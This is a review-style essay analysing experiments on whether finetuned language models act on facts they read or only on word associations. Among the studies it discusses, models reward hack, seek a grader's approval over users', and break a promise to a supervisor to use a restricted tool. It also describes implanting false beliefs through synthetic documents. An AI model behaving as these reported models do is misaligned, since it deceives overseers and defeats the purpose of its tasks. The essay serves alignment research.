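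In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured co-occurrence directly instead of inferring it from a response to "not". They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so the model had to learn that the two belong together. They then measured how much more probable the spoken word "book" became when the scene contained a book rather than, say, a toy.

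Early in training, counts of how often a word's two tokens had appeared near each other became better at predicting the size of this effect. Later, the counts predicted it less well, although the effect kept growing. In LSTMs, an older type of network, the counts became steadily more predictive but the effect hardly grew. Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain what the first group of models learned. They counted only whether the two tokens appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens, so a finer measure of association might explain more. The same check would be easy to add to a finetuning experiment, where researchers have every training document and can count the pairs exactly.

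### Training on claims that the text denies

Researchers can also train a model on documents that deny a claim. If the model learns only which words go together, these documents should teach it much the same thing as documents that assert the claim.

gabeorosan, in *gabeorosan's shortform*, describes an informal test of this, inspired by a recent paper on "negation neglect". Models finetuned on false documents mostly ignored a plain warning such as "The document below is false". They came to believe the claims significantly less when the text attributed the document to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert said that it was false. The framings were of roughly similar length.

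Word association could explain why the plain warning failed, but so could the training objective. Training makes every word of a document more probable, including the words below a warning. Even a model that understood the warning perfectly would have to learn to predict the false text, and that learning might carry over to prompts without the warning.

The success of the other framings is harder to explain by simple co-occurrence, since the claim's words still appear together. gabeorosan suggests, plausibly, that models respond better to framings that resemble those in the ordinary text they were trained on. But word association may still contribute, because a novelist's name has its own associations and an expert's rebuttal may add words that compete with the claim. These are one person's experiments, so they are better treated as a reason to run a larger test than as a settled result.

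An older experiment suggests that denials within a sentence work better. Meinke and Evans finetuned models on statements about the gender of teachers in various countries. To teach that a country's teachers are mostly men, for example, they used 100 versions of "almost all teachers are men" and 100 versions of "almost no teachers are women", so words for men and women appeared with the country about equally often. A model that learned only word associations should have shifted toward neither gender, but the models shifted toward the one that the statements implied.

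### Statements that conflict with demonstrations

That result comes from the largest of Meinke and Evans's three tasks. All three train a model on demonstrations that follow a pattern, and on descriptions of cases missing from the demonstrations. Some of these descriptions contradict the pattern. Their measure is the change in the model's preference between two answers, compared with a control model that trained on the demonstrations alone. For the medical-advice task, it is

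effect = *s* × [log(*p*<sub>M</sub>(advice) / *p*<sub>M</sub>(refusal)) − log(*p*<sub>D</sub>(advice) / *p*<sub>D</sub>(refusal))],

where *D* is the control model and *M* is the model that also trained on descriptions. The sign *s* is +1 if the descriptions recommend advice and −1 if they recommend refusal, so a positive effect means that the model moved the way the descriptions said. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm unit. An effect of 0.7 nats roughly doubles the odds of the answer that the descriptions favour.

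In the medical task, the control models had learned to refuse questions about body parts and help with questions about household objects, including ones they had not seen, with 95% accuracy. Meinke and Evans took "Sure" and "Sorry" as the first words of advice and refusal and compared their probabilities. In each run, the descriptions covered four body parts and four objects that were missing from the demonstrations, and recommended advice for half of each group and refusal for the other half. On average over 20 training runs, the descriptions shifted the preference between the two words by 0.58 nats (95% confidence interval ±0.36) in the direction they recommended. Meinke and Evans equate this to a rise from a 1% to a 3% chance of answering "Sure", but 0.58 nats takes 1% to about 1.8%, and the model would almost always refuse at either rate.

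The teacher task used short profiles that began with the teacher's gender. In the demonstrations, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women; in half of the runs, this was reversed. Six countries appeared only in descriptions. For example, a model might see mostly male teachers from France and Spain in the demonstrations, and read in a description that almost all teachers in Italy are women. The test prompt was "Teacher from Italy:".

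Meinke and Evans then made keyword matching harder in several ways. They prompted with a country's capital instead of its name, or wrote descriptions that mentioned only large cities and prompted with the country. In another version, the descriptions used "men" and "women" but never "male" or "female", the words the model had to produce. These are the average effects in nats:

| Version | GPT-3 ada | GPT-3 babbage | GPT-3 curie | GPT-3 davinci | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
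|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital city | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

They also tried profiles that put the teacher's name before the gender, so the model had to choose a man's or a woman's name before it reached either gender word. They ran this version only on Llama-2 7B, where the effect was 0.87 nats.

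Every effect is positive and nearly all are statistically significant, and Meinke and Evans conclude that simple word matching can't explain them. They are right about direct matches, but a model could still pass most of these tests through a chain of associations, because pretraining has already linked Rome to Italy, "women" to "female", and both to women's names. A longer chain should give a weaker effect, as most of the results show, but we would expect the same pattern if the model were drawing an inference from the description.

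The balance between affirmed and denied statements is stronger evidence, because no chain of associations leads to the right answer if both genders are equally associated with the country. However, GPT-4 wrote the statements, and the balance is only approximate. If GPT-4 sometimes turned "almost no teachers are women" into "nearly all teachers are men", the favoured gender would appear more often. A modest imbalance might be enough to produce an effect as small as 0.2 or 0.3 nats. Counting the words in the 200 statements would show whether there is such an imbalance.

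### The size of the effect and its growth with model size

The effects are small compared with what the descriptions imply. If the demonstrations alone lead a model to give a 20% chance that a teacher is a woman, davinci's effect of 0.52 nats raises it to about 30%, and Llama-2 7B's 1.46 nats raises it to about 52%. A model that fully applied the description would give about 90%. So the demonstrations usually had more influence than an explicit statement about the country.

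Davinci has more than 400 times as many weights as ada, but its effect was less than twice as large, and babbage's was smaller than ada's. Meinke and Evans had expected a stronger trend with size because of the chatbot experiments. They also ran a version with extra descriptions that agreed with the demonstrations, to show the model that descriptions are accurate. In that version, the trend within the GPT-3 family almost disappeared, with effects of 0.61, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.64 from the smallest model to the largest. Both Llama-2 models are much smaller than davinci but showed larger effects, so something other than size matters more.

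These results may differ from those of the chatbot experiments partly because the measure is different. Ada scored zero on almost every chatbot task, yet a description could shift its probabilities here. A chatbot score rises only when the right answer becomes likely enough for the model to produce it, whereas the measure in nats records any shift in probability and so can detect a weak influence. But a positive result doesn't show that the influence would change what a model does.

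The third task, writing weather reports, gave a similar result with one exception. Davinci trained on reports for January to October that became steadily rainier, along with statements that November or December was very sunny or very rainy. The effect of the statements was 0.34 nats, enough to change a 20% chance of rain to 26%. It was about the same when the reports alternated between rainy and sunny months. But when the reports covered years instead of months, with sunny even years and rainy odd ones, the effect was −0.01 ± 0.22 nats.

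This null result comes from only four training runs, so a small effect is still possible. Meinke and Evans did not expect the null result and do not explain it. Davinci continued the alternating pattern into unseen years but not into unseen months, so the demonstrations may have given it a stronger prediction for years that the descriptions had to overcome. This can't fully explain the result, because the models also extended the pattern to unseen countries in the teacher task, where the descriptions did have an effect.

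### Two sources that contradict each other

A model that uses what documents state should also be able to learn which documents to trust. Berglund and colleagues tested this in their Experiment 2, which used two invented news outlets. Each of the 60 chatbots in the experiment had two conflicting descriptions. A description labelled "TechNews" might say that a chatbot answers in German, while one labelled "BusinessNews" gives it a different task.

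For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also contained a description with no source label that agreed with one of the two conflicting descriptions. Berglund and colleagues call these unlabelled descriptions demonstrations, though they only state the task and don't show the behaviour. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it. The other 20 chatbots had only the conflicting pair, and the researchers tested which of the two GPT-3 davinci would give.

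| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

In the last row, neither source was more reliable, so one would expect the model to agree with TechNews 50% of the time. The observed 60% is close to that, and the difference may reflect a slight bias toward the name.

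Simple co-occurrence counts don't predict these results. At every level of reliability, each of the 20 test chatbots appeared with both of its tasks, once for each source. A model that relied on how often a chatbot's name appeared with each task should have scored about 50% in every row. Only the text about the other 40 chatbots changed between rows, so the model must have learned something general from that text and applied it to the test chatbots, for which it had no such evidence.

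The model may have learned something simpler than trust. The unlabelled descriptions usually repeated what TechNews said, so the model could have learned that text without a label resembles text labelled "TechNews". If the test prompt also had no label, that rule would produce the right answers even if the model hadn't learned that one outlet is accurate and the other isn't. Reaching 92% at 75% reliability doesn't require careful judgement either, because a model that gave the TechNews version a 75% probability would choose it every time if it always produced its most probable answer.

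Slocum and colleagues note that earlier research suggests models settle conflicts in their training data by following the more frequent claim or the source that appears more trustworthy. Berglund and colleagues kept the frequencies equal, which isolates the effect of the source but doesn't show how strong it is. A useful extension would repeat the BusinessNews description of each test chatbot several times while keeping TechNews the more reliable source. If the model still gave the TechNews version, its knowledge of the sources would have outweighed how often the chatbot's name appeared with each description.

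The experiment also tests only recall, and even ada could recall facts about chatbots whose behaviour it couldn't produce. Berglund and colleagues tried a harder version in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive.

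## Documents that never show the correct action

The chatbot descriptions contain no German text, but they state that Pangolin answers in German, so a model could answer in German by imitating Pangolin. A stricter design gives the model a fact that implies the right action, but never shows that action or describes anyone taking it. For example, the documents might state that the examiners at a certain school give extra marks for answers in German. If a model then writes in German when it takes an exam for that school, it must have inferred what to write from what the examiners reward, because it had no example to copy and no German-speaking character to imitate.

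### Leaks and familiar behaviours

Documents can show the correct action by accident, and researchers mostly look for such leaks by reading. Berglund and colleagues could check all their descriptions by hand, as could Imran and colleagues, because they had at most a few thousand short texts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, needed about 110,000 documents. They vetted the outline behind each set of documents and revised the generation process until the texts kept to the intended facts. Checking outlines can miss a stray sentence in a single document. Whether a sentence counts as a leak can also be a matter of judgement. One document in their study reports that solutions written in a certain style have a 96% pass rate, which comes close to describing programs that use the style.

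Leaving the correct action out of the documents stops a model from copying it, but a behaviour familiar from pretraining, such as writing German, can still be easy to trigger. An unfamiliar behaviour, such as writing in an invented cipher, would fix this, but the model might then fail because it can't do the task. Højmark and colleagues instead chose two equally familiar actions and let the documents determine which one was right.

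### A reward that secretly favours German

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In Experiment 3, Berglund and colleagues tested whether descriptions of chatbots could help a model find a hidden way to score well.

They finetuned LLaMA-7B on the usual descriptions and trained a control model on the same texts without the ones about Pangolin. The two training sets differed by less than 10%. Both models then went through reinforcement learning with English prompts that requested a one-sentence film review and asked how Pangolin would respond. The reward was

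reward = sentiment + 10 × German,

where "sentiment" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and "German" is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. An English review could earn at most 1 point, while any German review earned at least 10. The prompts never mentioned German.

The researchers ran this 50 times for each model. The control models learned to write more positive reviews, levelled off at a reward of about 0.95 and never found the German bonus. After 500 training steps, the models trained on the Pangolin documents answered in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. The German bonus accounts for 8.8 points of that, which leaves an average sentiment score of only about 0.36. Either these models had stopped writing positive reviews, or the sentiment classifier, which was trained on English film reviews, could not recognise praise in German.

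The descriptions clearly caused the difference, but they may not have had to do much. If a model replies in German with probability *p*, the chance of at least one German reply in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A model that replies in German once in a million times has a 1% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 attempts, while a model that does it once in 10,000 times has a 63% chance. Any German reply scores at least ten times as much as any English one, so training quickly makes German replies more common once one occurs. The large gap in final reward could therefore come from a tiny difference in how often the models reply in German at the start, and a link between "Pangolin" and "German" could cause that difference without the model using the stated fact.

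Another measurement from the experiment suggests that the starting rates could have been this low. The documents described Narwhal, which had a different task in the earlier experiments, as speaking Spanish, but contained no examples of it doing so. Before reinforcement learning, the model replied in Spanish as Narwhal about 0.01% of the time. It may have replied in German as Pangolin at a similar rate, although LLaMA-7B had done so 9% of the time with another prompt and slightly different training data.

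The documents also gave the model no information about the reward. They described what Pangolin does, and the researchers chose a reward that favoured the same behaviour. So the model only had to try German once, without working out beforehand that it would score well.

One side result hints that the model learned something more general than a link between two words. During reinforcement learning, Narwhal's Spanish replies rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, although every training prompt named Pangolin and only German earned the bonus. Berglund and colleagues see this as circumstantial evidence that the model was also learning, very slightly, to reply in whatever language a chatbot's description requires. But a general drift away from English could also explain the increase. If the model had learned the broader rule, Barracuda's French replies should have increased too, but they stayed at around 6%.

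A control model trained on the statement that Pangolin refuses to answer in German would be more informative. If reinforcement learning found the bonus just as quickly for that model, a higher chance of answering in German would be enough to explain the original result.

### Inferring a chatbot's name from its replies

Imran and colleagues tested whether a model can infer a chatbot's name from its replies. They showed the model up to ten example replies and ran 100 conversations for each number of examples.

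Without any examples, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84% of the time, and it called itself Axolotl, the next most common name, less than 1% of the time. The German replies had a real effect, raising the odds of "Pangolin" a little more than fivefold, but the model was already strongly inclined towards the right answer. This inclination may have hurt its performance on the other two chatbots. Imran and colleagues also note that "Pangolin" can take fewer tokens to write than the other names, but this would not explain why the model was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour.

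They suggest two ways the model could have identified the chatbot's name from German text. It might infer the description that fits the replies and then recall which chatbot has that description. Or training might have placed the name and the description so close together in its internal representation that German text activates both. They propose questions that could distinguish these explanations, such as which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the chatbot that wrote them is named after an amphibian. A direct link from German text to "Pangolin" would not be enough to answer either question. They do not report results for these questions.

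Another experiment tested whether descriptions make a behaviour easier to learn. It used Axolotl, the chatbot whose words begin with vowels, because a reply can show this behaviour to any degree. Two copies of GPT-4o, only one of which had already trained on the chatbot descriptions, trained in seven stages on replies with a rising share of such words, from 30–40% in the first stage to over 90% in the last. The copy trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% words beginning with vowels after four stages, while the other needed all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

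A lucky first attempt could explain the result of Experiment 3 but not this one, because here both copies trained on the same examples of the behaviour. But the control model had received no earlier finetuning. The descriptions had also made the other copy's answers shorter, as Imran and colleagues acknowledge, and it is easier to use mostly words that begin with vowels in a short answer. A control model trained only on the Pangolin and Albatross descriptions would have removed both differences.

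The model's answers about its own name don't fit the researchers' explanation very well either. If it learned faster because it had recognised itself as Axolotl, it should have used that name more as its behaviour became more typical of Axolotl. Its use of the name peaked after the second stage and then mostly declined, while its lead over the control model appeared only at the fourth stage. By the sixth, it called itself Axolotl less often than before the staged training began. It may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on other text, but then it is unclear why it learned faster.

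### Documents that describe the model itself

In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking, a behaviour that matters more for safety. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as by tampering with the tests that check a program. The experiment used two sets of synthetic documents, one saying that Claude often reward hacks and the other saying that it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it.

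The researchers finetuned pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a flawed product. The prompts included examples of honest work. These are the results for the two most capable models:

| Measure | Model | Before | "Claude reward hacks" | "Claude never reward hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
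| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward | XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Documents that describe Claude as a reward hacker increased reward hacking in these models, and documents that deny it reduced the behaviour. Keywords about reward hacking and machine learning were about equally frequent in both sets, so if the models had only picked up the vocabulary, both sets should have changed their behaviour in the same direction. The results were less consistent in smaller models. The first set didn't increase reward hacking in one of them, and the second didn't reduce it in another, which had trouble staying on task.

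Models reasoned about reward more after training on either kind of document, though the increase was much larger with the documents that describe Claude as a reward hacker. Hu and colleagues point out that some of the other documents explain that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A model could have started mentioning reward because it had learned this claim or because the documents mention reward so often.

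The main problem is that the documents describe the behaviour the researchers later measured. A model that learns that Claude cheats, and then plays Claude, will cheat more, without needing to work out that cheating would be rewarded or being motivated by the reward. A description of a dishonest assistant can also bring in other traits of such a character, and these models became more deceptive and more inclined to flatter a user's political views. The two sets of documents changed behaviour in opposite directions, but they also describe opposite characters, so imitation explains the result as well as the use of a fact does.

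The finding still matters to developers, because a model that cheats by imitation is still cheating. After more realistic further training, the most harmful effects largely disappeared, but some of the milder ones remained. But testing whether a model acts on what it has learned about rewards requires documents that describe the rewards but not the model.

### Opposite claims about what a grader rewards

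In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used documents that never show the correct action to test whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek approval from the grader, the automated process that scores their work, instead of doing what users or developers want. The two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

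The researchers began with three neutral choices of programming style. One was whether to build a list with a loop or with a list comprehension, which does the same job in one line. The others were between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. The documents attributed preferences to four authorities: OpenAI's code grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European Union law. They included memos, training manuals, news articles and forum threads. The researchers focused the documents on what each authority wants and avoided describing AI models acting on those preferences, because a model could imitate the described behaviour.

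An early version, in which the documents described only one authority at a time, didn't work. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known authority, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning suggested a cause. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law requires list comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too. That inference is sensible, but a model that had only learned to associate good code with list comprehensions would also have shifted by the same amount each time, so the result alone doesn't show whether the models made the inference or only learned the association.

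The final version puts two authorities in conflict. The researchers finetune two copies of the same model. One copy reads that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other reads the reverse. Each copy trains once on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each authority, with almost exactly equal amounts of text. If *R* is the share of replies that use list comprehensions, the result is

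gap = *R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The researchers mostly report the difference in log-odds, log(*R* / (1 − *R*)), so that results are comparable even when a style is already very common or very rare.

This arrangement also protects against some leaks. An article in favour of list comprehensions may well contain one, which could push the model towards that style. But each copy is trained on as many articles in favour of loops, and the other copy is trained on a matching set with the authorities swapped, so these effects should roughly cancel. The design is still vulnerable to documents that show models obeying the grader more often than obeying users.

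### Models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. One tried to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. To build each version, they told the model to favour one authority in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that the preference appeared to be the model's own, and finetuned the model on them. This training did not include the style choices used in the later test.

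On short Python tasks, every version sided with the authority it had learned to please. When the documents set the grader against users, for example, the version that aimed to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points. The results also held on three other kinds of coding task, except that the version that aimed to please users sided very slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its aim least well. Training had still moved it towards users on all four kinds of task. That explanation is reasonable, but one of the three models with a known aim still gave the wrong answer on most of the tests.

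They then used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For the gpt-oss-120b version, the average gap in the grader's favour on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mention the tricks these models had learned, so the models were not just responding to descriptions of their own habits.

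These comparisons are hard to explain as a direct effect of the documents' wording. The same documents changed behaviour by very different amounts, depending on which preferences the model had already learned. If the documents had only made one style more likely in any coding task, their effects should have been more similar across models.

### Keeping or breaking a promise

The study mainly tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Conflicts that did not involve the grader produced much smaller changes.

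Højmark and colleagues then replaced programming style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. Some documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Others said the reverse. In the test, the model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task and could get access only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The researchers counted how often the model made the promise and then used the tool.

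| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The choice of documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. Each figure comes from a single finetuned model. When the researchers repeated one of their programming-style experiments five times, the rates varied by only 4 to 6 points, though the five training sets shared most of their documents. Variation of that size can't explain the late result, but it could account for a substantial part of the early one. A second test, in which the model has to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, produced the same pattern.

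The 87% is easy to misread, because the documents did not make the late checkpoint break more promises. It was already doing so at about that rate before it read any of them. In the early checkpoint, *both* kinds of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promises more prominent in general, whichever side the grader was on. One can write this as

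log-odds of breaking the promise = *b* + *t* ± *c*,

where *b* is the model's starting point, *t* is the effect of reading about the topic at all, and *c* is the effect of the specific claim, added when the grader rewards completion and subtracted when it rewards honesty. The difference between the two copies is 2*c*, so the topic effect drops out. For the early checkpoint, *c* is about 0.4 and *t* must be more negative than −0.4, since both copies fell below the starting point. For the late checkpoint, *c* is about 2.1, and the topic effect seems to have roughly cancelled it in one condition and doubled the fall in the other.

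This calculation is valid only if both claims are equally strong. The late checkpoint may already have behaved as if graders reward finished tasks. Documents that confirmed this would then have changed its behavior little, while documents that contradicted it would have changed it a lot. Either way, comparing one finetuned copy with the original model would have been misleading. The early checkpoint became more honest after training on the documents about a grader that rewards completion.

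These documents also come closer to showing the action than the ones about programming style do. They describe situations where an obstacle blocks a task, and state whether an agent earns its reward by secretly breaking the rules or by admitting failure. The promise test is a similar situation. The documents describe the dishonest act as something a grader would reward, though they don't report that models do it. A model could also be imitating a character it already knew from pretraining, the AI system that does anything for reward, and filling in the details from the documents.

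### Beliefs that models stated but did not use

In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models correctly answered direct questions about the implanted grader preferences but often ignored them in coding tasks. The researchers had followed a standard recipe for synthetic document finetuning, which mixes in ordinary web text and marks each synthetic document with a special prefix, partly to stop models from bringing up the new facts everywhere. Removing the web text and the prefixes made the beliefs more likely to affect the models' behaviour in the tasks.

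The problem did not go away completely. In the promise task, Kimi K2.5 almost never used one particular style of the two error-handling styles, regardless of which authority was supposed to want it. The relevant preferences appeared in its written reasoning in only about 1% of these attempts. The same gap between recall and action appeared in the chatbot experiments, which used much weaker models. A model's failure to act on a fact is therefore poor evidence that it learned only the words, because it may not have recalled the fact when it acted.

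The comparison between the o3 checkpoints is also hard to interpret, because the late checkpoint might have been better at recalling the grader's preference but no more inclined to satisfy it. All four checkpoints could almost always state the preference when asked. But in the ten coding tests that the researchers added for o3, the late checkpoint mentioned the implanted preferences more often than the early one, even when both reasoned for the same length of time. In the attempts with the longest reasoning, the late checkpoint mentioned them about 11% of the time and the early one 1%.

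Højmark and colleagues checked this by looking only at attempts in which the model's reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The grader's advantage still grew during training, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each of the three opposing authorities. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of the ten added tests, and attempts in which a model thinks about the grader are unlikely to be typical. Better recall probably explains part of the increase.

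Even answers to direct questions depended on a model's goal. The version of gpt-oss-120b that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership was trained on documents saying that European law prefers list comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. It almost always stated the leadership's preference correctly, but it did so for the law's preference only 27% of the time. A closer look at its answers found that it swapped the two preferences about a third of the time. In another 18% of answers, it recalled both and then gave the one that would please the leadership. When trained only on the documents about the law, it answered correctly every time. The facts were therefore easy to learn, but the model sometimes confused whose preference was whose when it had to learn two opposite ones.

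### What an association with "grader" could explain

Both copies of a model were finetuned on documents about the same authorities and the same behaviours, so the difference between them must come from which preference the documents attach to which authority. The topic, exposure to the words, and general damage from finetuning can't explain it. This comparison rules out much more than Experiment 3 does, because the control model there wasn't trained on anything about Pangolin.

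But swapping the preferences also swaps the associations. The word "grader" appears in articles that recommend list comprehensions in one set of documents and loops in the other. A coding task might evoke the concept of a grader, which might then make the associated style more likely. This could happen even if the model did not want the grader's approval or understand that the grader rewards the style. Consistent with this, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences in their reasoning far more than those of users or the leadership, which they almost never mentioned. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could also strengthen the link between coding and grading, which would make the gap grow during training.

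Højmark and colleagues consider a version of this objection. They suggest setting the grader against an authority even more closely connected with programming, such as Python's official style guide, but they have not run that experiment. They point out that the grader's advantage also grew in the ten added tests, which involve dilemmas such as whether to disable a safety monitor. In 20 of the 30 comparisons on these tests, the probability of an increase was above 95%. However, the model still has to write Python code in all ten, so they only partly answer the objection.

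The models with known aims are better evidence against this explanation. All of them should associate a coding task with graders, yet the version that aimed to please the leadership used the leadership's style. However, that version had learned to write about the leadership in its reasoning, and it could then have produced the style by association with the name. The results therefore show that a model's aim determines which authority it reasons about, but they don't fully show that it uses the relation between that authority and the style.

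Some of the models' written reasoning goes beyond simple association. In one example, the late o3 checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats lying as a serious failure and considers whether the task is a test of this. It decides that its score will probably depend on the coding tests, then makes the promise and breaks it. This reasoning keeps track of who wants what and works out the consequences. The researchers chose the example because it was striking, and other attempts contain much less reasoning of this kind. The model also wrote out the facts before acting on them, so this is not out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense.

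Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints still favoured the grader, but the gap did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one. They think the late checkpoint was more likely to notice that it was being tested, and they trust the document method more. They may be right, but their reasoning partly relies on the expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, which is what they set out to measure.

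A more direct test of association would keep "grader" equally close to both styles and swap only the verbs. One set of documents would state that the grader rewards list comprehensions and penalises loops, and the other would state the opposite, with every word equally frequent in both. The existing documents may already come close to this, since an article in favour of loops would plausibly mention list comprehensions too. Counting how often "grader" appears near each style would show how close they come.

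## Implanted facts on distant tasks, under challenge and after further training

Højmark and colleagues' models could often state an implanted preference without acting on it, so a correct answer to a direct question is a poor guide to how a model will use a fact. Slocum and colleagues proposed a broader measure called belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It has three parts:

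- **Generality:** does the model apply the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related to it?
- **Robustness:** does the model keep to the claim when it reasons for longer, or when someone challenges it?
- **Internal representation:** do the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, look the same for the claim as for true statements?

"Belief" here means only that the model behaves as if the claim were true. A model that had merely memorized a sentence or linked two words should do badly on these tests, but one that had learned many connected associations might not.

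### The claims and the documents

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims in four classes, depending on how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
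| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news in the training data |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | None |

The claim that cakes bake best at 450°F is in the egregious class. Each claim's 40,000 synthetic documents came from a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true. The account included details that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still last as long under a different law of gravity. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific documents of each type, and then wrote and revised them. The researchers mixed these documents, about 20 million tokens in all, with 40,000 pages of ordinary web text and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on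 the mixture, usually with one claim per model.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and direct weight editing. Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that argued for the claim, and the researchers used the most convincing one. They edited the weights with AlphaEdit, which finds a layer that holds the existing fact and changes its weights so that a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, leads to a new answer. AlphaEdit works on single short facts, so the researchers had to split each account into separate sentences.

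### Using the cake temperature in three tasks

The generality tests use tasks whose answers the claim should affect. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and, without the prompt mentioning the claim, say what temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs. Claude judged whether each answer better fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

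Prompting and finetuning on documents both worked well on all three kinds of task, though less well for egregious claims. Models that had learned the inverse-cube law gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Weight editing mostly failed. It often implanted one detail or consequence of a claim but not a coherent whole, and more rewordings of each fact didn't help.

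The finetuned models had trained on articles and reports, not on coding tasks, so they can't have been copying whole answers. They also gave answers that fitted the claims when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Every document was in English, so strict text reproduction can't explain those answers.

However, the published answers contain a lot of recited material. One false account says that a Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. A model finetuned on this account was asked whether a university's finance degree should include psychology. It recommended psychology courses and cited Marconi's research, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%, all of which come from the account. The recommendation follows sensibly from the false claim, but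 a model that retells the story whenever "trading" and "psychology" come up might write the same answer.

A numerical estimate from the same model is even less convincing. The question was how much tuition revenue universities in the north-eastern United States earn from degrees that combine psychology and finance. The model gave the invented research as a reason for high demand, then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students and an annual fee of $64,350, but it didn't derive any of these numbers from the claim. Its final estimate was $66 million, compared with about $23 million from the prompted and edited models. The claim may have raised the numbers, but one answer from each model is too little to tell.

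The judge's instructions probably favour recitation. For estimates, they tell Claude to count an answer as belief only if it treats specific details of the false account as real, not if it merely points in the same direction. This keeps vague answers from being counted as belief. But a bakery budget that mentions 450°F could count even if the temperature didn't affect the total, and a budget that was higher because of hotter ovens might not count if it never gave the temperature.

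Comparing the totals would be better. Researchers could train one model on documents that give the right temperature as 450°F and another on documents that give it as 250°F, then ask each for the budget many times. If the first model consistently gave higher budgets, the stated temperature must have affected the calculation.

### Adversarial prompts and debate

In one test, Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This lowered belief only slightly in models finetuned on documents, but substantially in prompted models. In another test, Claude debated the models, spending four turns pointing out contradictions in the claim. The finetuned models mostly held their position and often argued back, while the prompted models often gave in.

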